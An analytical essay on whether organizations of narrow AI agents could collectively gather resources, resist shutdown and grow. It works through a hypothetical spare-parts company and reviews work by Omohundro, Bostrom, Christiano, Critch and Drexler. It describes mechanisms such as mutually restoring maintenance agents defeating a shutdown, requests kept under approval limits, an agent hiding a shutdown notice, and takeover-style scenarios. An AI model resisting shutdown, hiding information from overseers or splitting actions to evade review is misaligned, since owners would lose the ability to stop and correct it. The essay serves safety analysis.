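# Instrumental convergence in organizations of AI agents when no single agent seeks power

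## The claim and the ideas it builds on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means, such as resources, continued operation and unchanged goals. Writers on AI safety usually argue for it by considering a single AI agent that has one goal and plans its own actions. A newer and less developed claim is that many AI agents working together could gather resources, resist shutdown and expand, even though each agent only does its own small job.

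A hypothetical company sells spare parts for washing machines and has four AI agents in place of departments. The buying agent has orders never to run out of stock or server capacity. The staffing agent starts additional agents whenever work piles up. The maintenance agent restarts whatever stops running and keeps copies of everything with a second hosting firm. The sales agent looks for customers. The owners track only the number of parts shipped per week. As sales grow, work piles up, so the staffing agent starts more agents and the buying agent rents servers for them. After a year, the company has several times the capacity the owners had in mind, and when an owner switches off part of it, that part is running again a minute later, even though none of the four agents has ever reasoned about the company's size or survival.

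The story is meant only to clarify what the claim is about. It leaves out budgets, accountants and the person who has the hosting password, so it doesn't show that real companies would develop this way.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and the convergence thesis

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values filing for its own sake, but people with very different aims do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly any aim.

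Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early statement of the idea for machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in the accompanying talk, published as a transcript in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so given its goal, it should prevent that. For the same sort of reason, it would break into other machines to copy itself and take whatever resources it could get. The talk defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever its internal design. The definition doesn't require a single program, though a group would still have to count as trying to accomplish something.

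Four years later, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the thesis in the form that most later writers use. Having certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realized, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The two lists of convergent means overlap heavily. The last column shows what these means would be for the spare-parts company.

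| Convergent means | Omohundro's drive | Bostrom's category | What it could be in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued operation | Self-protection | Self-preservation | Services that restart after a switch-off |
| Unchanged goals | Protecting the utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes) | Goal-content integrity | An old sales target that lives on in scripts after the owners change it |
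| Better thinking | Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | A stronger model behind each agent |
| Better methods | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | Faster warehouse software |
| More resources | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Stock, money, server capacity |

Bostrom qualified nearly every instrumental goal on his list. An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only if its goal extends some way into the future. An agent with reliable expert advice at hand may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that faces rivals of similar strength. The thesis predicts which means an agent will value, but that isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

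One of his qualifications applies directly to groups. Software agents can copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities, so they may not care much whether any particular copy survives. A population of such agents might be closer to what Bostrom calls a "functional soup" than to a society of separate persons, and it might be more useful to track the goals that persist in it than the individual agents. Something similar could be true of the spare-parts company, where the weekly shipping target would remain even if the owners replaced all four agents.

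The thesis is disputed even for a single agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, restates it roughly as the claim that a rational agent given a random final goal will more likely than not pursue the convergent means. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is such a means, but doubts how much one can predict from it, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He also discusses two sharper critics, the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but denies that power-seeking has been shown to be one. Thorstad thinks the formal arguments for convergent power-seeking fail to establish what their proponents claim. Any argument that extends the thesis from agents to organizations therefore starts from a premise that specialists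 still dispute.

### What an AI organization is

An AI organization is a system of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards the same assigned result. This definition closely follows the one in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments used two kinds of organization. One was a consultancy, in which agents with jobs such as web search or financial projections worked on a client's business problem and emailed each other. The other was a software team, in which a project manager and several coders had to produce a working program of four to six files.

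An organization of AI agents commonly has four parts. An orchestrator (the project manager, in the software team) divides the overall assignment into pieces and hands them out. Specialist agents, or subagents, each get a piece, a set of instructions and some tools, such as a search engine, a payment account or a terminal. A shared memory holds what they all need to know, and may be just a folder of files or a message log. The fourth part is a metric. The orchestrator is optional, and Shen and colleagues also tried flat and randomly connected groups, but developers now train models with the orchestrated arrangement in mind. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes training in which agents learn to work as subagents under an orchestrator, and expects more of it as AI companies prepare their agents for larger tasks.

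The assigned metric is the quantity, such as revenue or tasks completed, that people use to steer and judge the organization's work. It is a proxy for what the owners want and is rarely identical to it. For example, one of the software teams had to write a news article recommender with view counts as the business goal, and a program can raise view counts in ways a publisher would not approve of.

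A narrow agent is one whose instructions and aims extend no further than its own task, however capable it is. The same general-purpose model may fill every role in the company and be able to plan for the whole business if asked, but an agent that only tries to keep the shelves full is still narrow. In the software teams, the members solved their subproblems in isolation, and Shen and colleagues found no agent keeping track of the ethics of the work as a whole.

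### The claim in premises

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. People steer an AI organization by an assigned metric. They keep, fund and copy the ways of working that raise it and drop the others.
2. For a wide range of assigned metrics, an organization scores higher if it has more resources, keeps running and grows.
3. Narrow agents can supply these things in pieces. Each piece falls within some agent's task, and no agent needs to see what the pieces add up to.
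4. Nobody, human or AI, reliably checks the total and stops it.
5. Therefore AI organizations with very different metrics will tend to acquire resources, resist shutdown and expand, although each agent in them only does its narrow task.

Premise 2 is Bostrom's thesis with "organization" substituted for "agent" and "metric" for "final goal". In the original, an intelligent agent recognizes what would help it and acts accordingly, and Bostrom expects more of this behavior from more intelligent agents because they are better at recognizing what would help. But an organization of narrow agents may contain no agent that recognizes what would help the organization. Steering by the metric (premise 1) and the division of labor (premise 3) must then produce the behavior without that recognition. If they can't, the company won't acquire more servers even when more servers would help it.

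The premise about missing checks is the most mundane of the four and perhaps the easiest to make false. A hard spending limit would provide much of the missing control. But the conclusion describes only a tendency, much as Omohundro's drives are present "unless explicitly counteracted", so one well-supervised organization that stays small does not refute it. This makes the claim more plausible but also harder to test.

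The claim has a strict and a weak version. In the strict version, the organization acquires resources, resists shutdown or expands even though no agent in it aims at any of these beyond its assigned task. A maintenance agent that restarts a server its owner has just switched off fits this version, because its job is to keep the server running. In the weak version, some agents do aim at these things, but only because of their role in the group or contact with it. For example, a sales agent might read a week of messages from colleagues worried about a closure and start hiding the shutdown notice from them. Nobody gave it that task, and it might never have done so alone.

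The two versions call for different precautions. Inspecting each agent as it works in the group should identify the agent responsible if the weak version is true, but could clear every agent and miss the problem if the strict version is true. Anderson makes a similar distinction in a footnote on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face: contact with the group may have made each agent worse, or one may treat the group itself as an agent that was worse than its members. It can be hard to tell from the public record which version applies, because outsiders rarely see what an agent was aiming at.

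### Three outcomes that need separate evidence

Acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and expanding all follow from one plan in the chess robot, but in an organization they may have quite different causes, so one could occur without the others. For example, the company could hoard server capacity and still shut down when first told to, and a team of five agents could restart itself indefinitely without ever adding a sixth.

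Every business buys things, so purchases alone prove nothing about resource acquisition. Evidence would have to show the organization acquiring more resources than its tasks require, or acquiring them in ways nobody authorized, and doing so under more than one metric. In Bostrom's example of such excess, an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as the extra checking has no downside for it. A company has to pay for extra checks, and how much that would weaken the tendency is an empirical question.

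An organization can resist shutdown only when someone with the authority to stop it tries to. A corrigible organization accepts correction and shutdown by authorized people without resisting. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes corrigibility as whether an agent will cooperate when people try to repair a mistake in its design. An organization that keeps working to an old metric after its owners have set a new one therefore also falls short of corrigibility. The review adds that shutdown can fail without any ill will, because if an agent has created subagents and people shut down the original, the subagents "may not get the message". A second command may stop those subagents. A group that restores itself each time, whichever part people stop, would be stronger evidence of resistance.

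Neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's has a separate entry for growth. Omohundro describes a robot that copies itself, and Bostrom derives expansion from the drive for resources. In an AI organization, growth can mean more agents, more copies or new lines of business. Whether it suggests instrumental convergence depends heavily on the metric the owners chose. If they reward revenue growth and the company grows, it has followed its instructions. Growth is stronger evidence when the organization could have met its metric at its old size, such as a fixed number of repairs per week.

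### Where the idea came from

Hints of a group version of the thesis are about as old as the thesis itself. Omohundro mentioned "collective agents that are made of many components" in his 2008 talk, but he argued that conflict between rational parts often makes the whole irrational, which if anything counts against smooth collective power-seeking. A decade later, Everitt and colleagues discussed Eric Drexler's proposal to do without goal-driven agents. They noted in one sentence that a system of specialized tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if none of the tools had them.

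In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) developed this worry in more detail. He described a society whose institutions get ever better at whatever they can measure, and in which patterns of behavior spread because they are good at gaining influence. One failure he imagined is an automated law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defends itself when people try to decommission it. He thought it made little difference whether the reasoning behind such behavior ran in one computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". He assumed that influence-seeking occurs somewhere but left open where, so his account is compatible with either version of the claim.

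Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, came closer to the strict version. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and the person in front may change several times on the way. In his main story, a web of automated companies slips out of human control, and competition keeps the process on course in the same way. Critch declined to call such processes agents because he thought it would confuse more than it helped.

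In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a general survey of the field, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) listed "emergent agency" among seven risk factors. They meant that harmless systems, once combined, may have goals or capabilities that differ in kind from those of the individual systems. They warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". In August 2026, Anderson, writing for the foundation that published the survey, quoted that warning and judged that the past year's incidents had borne it out. But the warning covers capabilities as well as goals, so agents that pool their skills can fit it even if the group has no goal of its own.

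## How narrow tasks could add up to acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and growing

Much of the argument depends on premise 3, that narrow agents can each contribute part of an outcome that none of them aims at. The spare-parts company can show how this might happen, using hypothetical numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Growth: an allocator with a surplus to spend

Suppose the owners add a fifth agent, an allocator, and tell it to spend each month's surplus on whatever raises the number of parts shipped. The company starts with 100 units of computing capacity. Each unit earns 0.10 a month after running costs, and a new one costs 1. In the first month the company earns 10, which the allocator spends on 10 more units. If it does the same every month, capacity grows by a tenth each time, so the company has 100 × 1.1¹², or about 314 units, after a year and about 985 after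 two.

The allocator never considers how big the company should be. It makes the same small decision every month, and the resulting growth compounds. The owners asked for parts to be shipped and never mentioned servers, so the servers are purely a means of shipping parts.

This result depends on steady returns, owners who leave the whole surplus in the company, and a metric that can always go higher. Without steady returns or full reinvestment, the company ends up much smaller.

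| Assumption | Units after a year |
|---|---|
| Steady returns, whole surplus reinvested | 314 |
| Steady returns, owners take half the surplus | 180 |
| Falling returns, allocator judged by parts shipped | 226 |
| Falling returns, allocator judged by monthly earnings | 150 |

The two rows with falling returns assume that the company serves its best customers first, so average earnings per unit drop as it grows. With K units, each earns 0.15 − 0.0005K a month, which is 0.10 at 100 units and zero at 300. Total earnings peak at 11.25 a month with 150 units, so an allocator that the owners judge by earnings stops there. If they judge it by parts shipped, it keeps buying as long as an extra server lets the company ship a few more parts and some surplus remains to pay for it. The company then approaches 300 units, twice as many, where it no longer earns anything.

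Growth can also stop because the metric has a ceiling. Say the company only has to clear a backlog of 12,000 repair requests within a year, and each unit clears 10 a month. The original 100 units finish exactly on time, so buying more wouldn't improve the result. If the owners also reward speed, the allocator has a reason to expand again. At 10% growth a month, the company finishes early in the ninth month, with 214 units. The buying then stops, but the company keeps the extra servers because none of the agents has the job of giving them back.

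The bluntest remedy is a spending limit that the allocator can't change. Whatever its instructions, the allocator can't reinvest money that the owners have already withdrawn.

### Shutdown: a maintenance agent that takes every stop for a crash

Software that restarts crashed programs is standard in data centers and doesn't need AI. In the spare-parts company, the maintenance agent does this for 100 workers, which are running copies of the various agents. Restoring a worker takes ten minutes.

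The owners now decide to wind the company down and stop 10 workers an hour. Without restorations, all 100 would be off after ten hours. But each stopped worker is restored after ten minutes, so only 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7, are down on average at any moment. A week later, more than 98 are still running. The average number down is the rate of stopping multiplied by the time a restoration takes, so keeping all 100 off would take about 600 stops an hour.

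Stopping the maintenance agent first would solve the problem. If it is one of the 100 workers and people pick workers at random, they stop it after ten hours on average, and from then on stopped workers stay stopped. If two maintenance agents restore each other, people have to stop both within the same ten minutes, which takes roughly 300 hours with random picks. An engineer might well add the second agent as a precaution against crashes, without planning it as a defense against the owners. People who know which two workers to stop can do it in a minute, so much of the resistance here comes from the owners not knowing their own system.

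The effect disappears if the maintenance agent recognizes an authorized stop. For example, the owners could enter every stop in a list that the agent checks before it restores anything, and the company would then be off after ten hours as intended. If the agent overlooks one entry in ten at random, the shutdown still works but takes about eleven hours. But if the list systematically leaves out 20 workers at the second hosting firm, the agent will restore them however often people stop them.

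One reason a company might build a maintenance agent without such a check is that attackers can also send stop signals, so the company has some interest in an agent that doesn't obey them too readily. The agent then needs a way to verify who sent the signal. When verification fails, it must either leave the worker off or restore it, and an agent whose instructions mention only uptime will restore it.

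Whether routine restarting counts as instrumental is debatable, but either way the company doesn't stay off when its owners shut it down. The example also leaves out agents that reason about whether to accept being stopped, a harder problem for which formal models exist.

### Resources: requests that look harmless one at a time

Suppose a company's owners want 20% more repeat orders and give that target to a planner, which divides it into subtasks for other agents. The sales agent asks for the order history, to see which machines are due for repair. The delivery agent asks for addresses and the hours when customers are at home. The support agent asks to send emails without waiting for approval. Whoever reviews these requests compares each one with its subtask, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The company can now contact any customer unprompted, knowing when their washing machine will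 probably break and when somebody will be home. No agent asked for that combined ability, and nobody approved it as a whole.

Spending can add up in the same way. If agents may spend up to 500 without a signature and the planner's 40 subtasks cost 400 each, the company spends 16,000 without the owners ever discussing it.

Permissions also add up over time unless they expire. Suppose the agents receive five new ones a week and need each for two weeks. If permissions lapse after use, about 10 are open at any time. If they don't, the company has 260 open after a year. The danger often comes from what two permissions allow together, and the number of pairs grows much faster, from 45 among 10 permissions to 33,670 among 260, which is too many to review by hand. Expiry dates would help more here than reviewing each request more strictly.

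This route fails as soon as somebody reviews the total. Reviewing the total is easy for money, because amounts add up and the owners can set one limit for the whole assignment instead of one per agent. It is harder for access to data, which has no common unit. Ten permissions may be harmless or may together give full control of the customer database. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph" for groups of agents that sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how people record and review the evidence. That would put all the requests in one place, but somebody would still have to decide which combinations are too much.

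The planner in this example splits the work because splitting is its job. If it had instead learned that large requests get refused, and kept its requests small for that reason, it would no longer be a narrow agent. Either planner would produce the same approval log, with 40 requests just under the limit, so reviewers couldn't tell from the log alone whether the strict version applies.

The maintenance and planning examples are thought experiments. There is better evidence for the general idea that agents faithfully doing their own tasks can together produce results their designers didn't want. Pierucci and colleagues cite market experiments in which AI agents divided up goods among themselves or competed less, without being told to, while each pursued its assigned goal. But those agents were sellers, who all profit when they avoid competing with each other. The experiments show that narrow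 goals can lead to unwanted group behavior, but not whether that behavior would include acquiring more servers or causing a shutdown to fail.

### Why owners might not correct the metric

In the cases so far, the owners could fix the problem by noticing it and changing the metric or the rules. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano gives a reason to doubt that they will. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows which attempts succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects the gap between how well people achieve easily measured goals and how well they achieve other goals to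 widen. For example, he expects reported crime to fall faster than actual crime, and wealth on paper to grow faster than actual control over resources.

At first the proxies serve people reasonably well. Companies that pursue profit mostly deliver things consumers value. Later, the most profitable methods left to find are manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. When investors try to do some good with their profits, their advisors manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. People respond with better proxies and bans on the worst abuses, and for a while this works. But the system becomes too complex for people to reason out how to repair it, so repairs are also left to trial and error, guided by another measurable target. By then, millions of systems optimizing simple goals work against large reforms. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone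 agrees things have gone wrong.

In the spare-parts company, the owners might notice that the sales agent is shipping parts nobody needs. If they then count only the parts customers keep, the agent may make returns difficult. If they add a satisfaction survey, it may learn to send the survey only to customers who are likely to be satisfied. Each correction is sensible, but the owners take a few months to discover that it hasn't worked.

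A bad metric may be easier to escape than this suggests. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximizing clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback as well. An economy can depend on a system and still be able to improve it, so something besides dependence must keep a bad metric in use.

In the second half of his post, Christiano describes one such thing. Training keeps policies that score well, and a policy that seeks influence will score well because doing a good job is a way to gain influence. He worries that very many goals lead to influence-seeking and only a few match what the designers intended. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. He doesn't know how often influence-seeking policies would appear, but he expects they would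 be hard to remove once they did, since a test that rewards systems for seeming harmless also rewards influence-seekers that seem harmless.

If the influence-seeker is one of the agents, the strict version no longer applies. A defender of that version has to explain what else would stop people from correcting the metric, and the usual answer is competition.

### Critch's production web

The best-known scenario in which competition has this effect is the production web, from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival firms turn it into management software. The software analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without their involvement. It soon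 replaces some chief executives too, and companies that hold back from using it fall behind.

The most automated companies close deals faster than the rest, so they increasingly trade with each other. This trade starts in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and soon includes manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. The companies form a web that needs no outside input. One company develops an engineering version of the software, which can also upgrade the management version. Within a few years nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

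Each company is now, loosely speaking, maximizing production in its industry. Its real objectives are huge networks of parameters that were trained to produce productive business practices and that nobody can interpret. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only appease them. Courts don't help because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that something is badly wrong, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

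Critch then retells the story with different agents taking the steps. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep pace, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies spend their money. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. When some people call for a shutdown, governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everybody who relies on them. In a fast variant, developers use free bargaining software to build autonomous trading organizations. Within about three months, many of these run their own AI research, and early in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that each produce five more factories a day.

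All the variants end the same way because competitive pressure corrects any deviation. If one company refuses to automate, its competitors take its customers. Critch calls this a control loop and thinks every robust agent-agnostic process probably has one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, stresses roles over individuals. In his view, someone explaining a market failure would check for monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what particular firms did.

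How people explain the disaster affects which remedy they favor. Those who attribute it to many agents that each played a part will want to give every agent strong preferences against pushing people aside, while those who attribute it to the pressure to produce will want to reduce that pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch recommends both remedies and thinks both are probably necessary.

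The web grows much as the spare-parts company does, by putting what it earns into more production, but here any company that stops doing this loses out to its competitors. The web resists shutdown because people depend on what the companies make, not because a maintenance agent restores them. Those with the authority to stop the companies can't use it without great harm to everyone. A list of authorized stops wouldn't help, because nobody would dare to add anything to it.

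Responsibility is also more scattered. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, has a category called "diffusion of responsibility" for harm from AI with so many creators that no one is uniquely accountable. The production web fits this category well, but the spare-parts company doesn't, because it has owners a court could name.

### Objections about owners, competition and the law

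Several people, including Christiano, objected to the scenario in the discussion that followed. Christiano asked why any company would maximize production if its AI systems did what its shareholders wanted. He argued that a company with such systems would automate, trade and invest as hard as the others, but the proceeds would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. He asked which decision, by which system, would take that money away from them. An automated chief executive acting in their interests could also explain to the board where things were heading.

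Critch replied that the board gives up control voluntarily. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so the members can check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board increasingly tells the chief executive to act without consulting them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead because other companies are doing the same. Every board would like the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

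Christiano saw this as a textbook case of a misaligned system, which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they want. If he is right, inspecting the chief executive would reveal the fault, and the production web isn't an example of the strict version. On Critch's account, the chief executive might well pass the inspection because it followed instructions and gave fair warning. The fault would lie in the lack of an agreement between boards. Critch's reply convincingly explains how boards could lose track of their companies, but it doesn't really explain why a company that follows instructions would refuse when the board finally asks for the money or tells it to stop.

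They also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure would be. Christiano argued that looking after people would cost very little, so companies that do it should survive for a very long time. He imagined an economy where people reinvest 99% of their income on average and one investor reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.

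Critch agreed that preserving human values is only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but thought the early advantage of ignoring them could be much larger. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency makes its culture a little more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. No single step is big enough to make the leaders negotiate, and over time the efficient factions take over both cultures. Christiano asked why people who care only about power should be better at getting it than people who want it for a good purpose and invest just as much. Critch answered that copying or funding the efficient faction is often the easiest way to gain influence. But that assumes the faction is already ahead, and they didn't settle why it would be.

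One admirer of the post raised a more practical doubt, that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. But big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel.

Other critics argued that governments would use their legal and military power to intervene. A handful of governments control most of the relevant industry, and they have regulated companies and even invaded small countries for much less than the survival of humanity. Leaders with honest AI advisors would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and would have every reason to cooperate. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction this century through a gradual race of this kind, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. These were personal estimates from 2021, not derived from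 a model. His better answer to the critics is probably the scenario in which countries relax their rules to attract business, because this could happen even if every government understood the danger, as long as several were unwilling to act first.

For a single AI organization, the disagreement is mainly about how much precautions cost. Suppose the owners of the spare-parts company spend 5% of the surplus on spending limits, stop lists and reviews of permissions. After a year they have 297 units of capacity, against 314 for a rival that spends nothing on precautions. Few companies would go under because of that difference. If the precautions took half the surplus, the company would have 180 units and might well lose its customers to the rival. A stop list and expiry dates for permissions should be cheap. Regular meetings at which people review everything the agents have decided could be very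 expensive, because the agents work so much faster than people. Critch expects boards to give up those meetings.

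## How this differs from the argument about a single agent

The two arguments reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different premises. The spare-parts company and the production web end up doing roughly what Omohundro's chess robot does. The robot does it because it has worked out what would help it play chess, but nobody in the company works out what would help the company.

| | Single agent | AI organization of narrow agents |
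|---|---|---|
| Location of the goal | Inside the agent, in whatever guides its choices | Outside the agents, in the owners' target and the budgets and instructions that refer to it |
| Link between means and ends | The agent predicts what each action will lead to | People or budget rules keep what has raised the metric |
| Stability of the goal | The agent protects it, because a successor with another goal wouldn't pursue it | Old scripts, contracts and instructions keep referring to it |
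| Meaning of shutdown | Stopping one program and its copies | Ending an activity that can go on with different agents |
| What an inspector finds | A plan with resources or survival as a step | Sensible decisions about stock, staffing and repairs |

People who want to change a single agent's goal have to alter the agent, and it has a reason to prevent them. The owners of the spare-parts company only have to overwrite a number on a dashboard, and no agent will object. But if 40 instructions and a courier contract refer to the old number and the owners miss half of them, the company keeps working partly toward the old target. More careful editing would fix this, but it might not work on an agent that protects its goal, since the agent could respond by hiding the goal better.

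The larger difference is in how each connects means to ends. A planning agent can foresee that being switched off would stop it from playing chess, even if nobody has ever switched it off. An organization that only repeats what has worked can't prepare for a kind of shutdown it has never been through. It might become very good at surviving monthly server failures but have no defense against a threat that a planner would have foreseen, such as the owners closing its bank account for the first time.

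Shutting down the organization is also different from shutting down its agents. If the owners canceled the shipping target and gave the four agents other work, the company would end even though every agent kept running. But the target would remain if all four agents were replaced, so agents that don't care about their own survival could make up an organization that is very hard to end.

### The coherence dilemma

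The most direct objection is that the group argument is either not new or wrong. Suppose the company's actions fit together into a plan. It rents servers ahead of a sales drive, moves money to a second bank and plays down its costs in reports to the owners. Then the company is one agent whose parts send each other messages. Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system already covers it, and so would the theorems about power-seeking, as far as they hold. If the actions don't fit together, and the buying agent rents servers that the staffing agent never uses, then nothing pushes the company toward resources or survival, and there is no reason to expect it to converge on anything.

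The objection is right that the argument about a single agent applies to a company that plans, but wrong that the same precautions do. To make a single agent safe, people read its reasoning or train it to accept correction. Both methods need a unit that people can examine and train. A company's plan may exist only in its joint policy, the rule for what all the agents together do in each situation, whether or not any one of them knows the whole rule. An inspector who calls the company an agent still doesn't know where to look for that rule.

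Even if a company doesn't plan, its incoherent behavior can have a direction, contrary to the objection's assumption. In one example, three of the company's agents vote each month on how to spend the surplus.

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Advertising | Stock | Servers | Return it to the owners |
| Buying | Stock | Servers | Advertising | Return it to the owners |
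| Staffing | Servers | Advertising | Stock | Return it to the owners |

In pairwise votes, advertising beats stock, stock beats servers and servers beat advertising, each by two to one. These votes form a cycle, so no ranking of the three purchases fits them, and one can't describe the company as maximizing anything when it chooses among them. But all three agents put returning the money last, because a richer owner doesn't make any of their tasks easier. The company therefore consistently prefers buying something to returning the money.

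So a group can converge without a coherent goal if its members' separate wants happen to align. The objection still has some force, because something has to align them. In the example, the way the ballot was set up did this. Defenders of the group argument usually say that in real organizations, feedback from the metric aligns the members' wants.

### Can feedback replace a planner?

Suppose an investor owns 100 companies like the spare-parts company. Ninety-five have a single maintenance agent, and each month server failures destroy one in ten of these. The other five happen to have two maintenance agents that restore each other, and they always survive. The investor replaces every lost company with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. On average, companies with two maintenance agents grow from 5% of the total to 40% after two years and 70% after three. Nobody planned this, and the investor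 may not know that the two types exist.

Living things are the obvious precedent. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought, while a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Natural selection removed the organisms that failed to sustain themselves. It also produced what he calls vicarious selectors, inner mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill. For example, an animal can reject a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, without being poisoned first.

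Heylighen himself draws a reassuring conclusion about AI. He argues that language models produce things for other people's use and take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no drive of their own to survive or compete. He also rejects instrumental convergence in general, because ranking all possible outcomes in a realistic world would take more computation than any physical machine could perform. If he is right about the computation, it is a serious problem for an agent that plans everything, but it doesn't affect the investor's 100 companies, because nobody there ranks outcomes.

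But the result in the investor example depended heavily on its setup. The companies differed in a way that affected the outcome, the investor copied the survivors, and the process ran for 36 rounds. A single company has no population of rivals to copy from. It can only keep or drop its own ways of working, and weekly sales are a noisy measure of which ones helped.

When owners do the selecting, feedback explains growth much more easily than resistance to shutdown, because growth raises the number the owners watch and a failed shutdown doesn't. Owners also have little reason to keep a company they know they can't stop. If the investor held a switch-off drill every month and closed each company that came back on by itself, the two-agent companies would be gone after the first drill. Resistance would have to arise as a by-product of something owners do reward, such as uptime, or through a process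 no owner controls, such as the competition between companies in Critch's scenario.

### Side effects and means

A critic could accept all this and still deny that it involves an instrumental goal. The company's servers heat the building more when the company ships more parts, but the heat is not a means of shipping parts. If the maintenance agent restarts whatever stops, a failed shutdown could likewise be a side effect.

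*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition helps to separate directed influence from accidental influence. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit influences its profit in a directed way, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it influences the water only by accident.

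A thermostat carries on as before if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the finished system is frozen and generally doesn't adapt, although the training process does.

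The maintenance agent, with its fixed instructions, resembles the thermostat. The company as a whole, together with whatever process determines which ways of working it keeps, could still be an agent in this sense. It could adapt to a change in what raises the metric without anyone in it making a plan. The coherence dilemma omits this possibility because it allows only for a planner or a set of unrelated actions.

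But under this definition, owners who do the adapting are part of the agent, so it is strange to say that the agent resists them. The strict version is therefore most plausible where the steering is automatic, for example where an allocator funds whatever raises the metric and no person looks at the result.

A shutdown that fails as a side effect is as much trouble for the owners as any other failed shutdown, but the cause affects what happens at other companies and after a fix. If the maintenance software is to blame, shutdowns will fail wherever companies use it, whatever their metrics, and a corrected version will end the problem. If the steering process favors staying on as a means, shutdowns should also come to fail at companies with quite different software. After the owners correct the software, shutdowns should start to fail in some other way.

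### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest argument that a group of AI systems need not behave like one powerful agent. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a task of limited scope and duration. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could do anything a general-purpose agent could.

Drexler argues that convergent means are useful for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but a translation system's only goal is to translate the current sentence, and gathering resources would slow it down. He adds that more intelligence doesn't change this, and that strong optimization can make a system safer if its developers penalize it for the resources it uses. Such training should remove a service's ability to plan outside its task, much as engineers remove a race car's room for passengers to make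 it faster.

He then argues that although each service may be rational in the economist's sense, which means that its choices fit some numerical ranking of outcomes, the group's choices need not fit one, because there is no standard way to add up the rankings of different agents. People may also want the services to work against each other, with one proposing actions and another criticizing them. A customer who distrusts one service can ask its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent.

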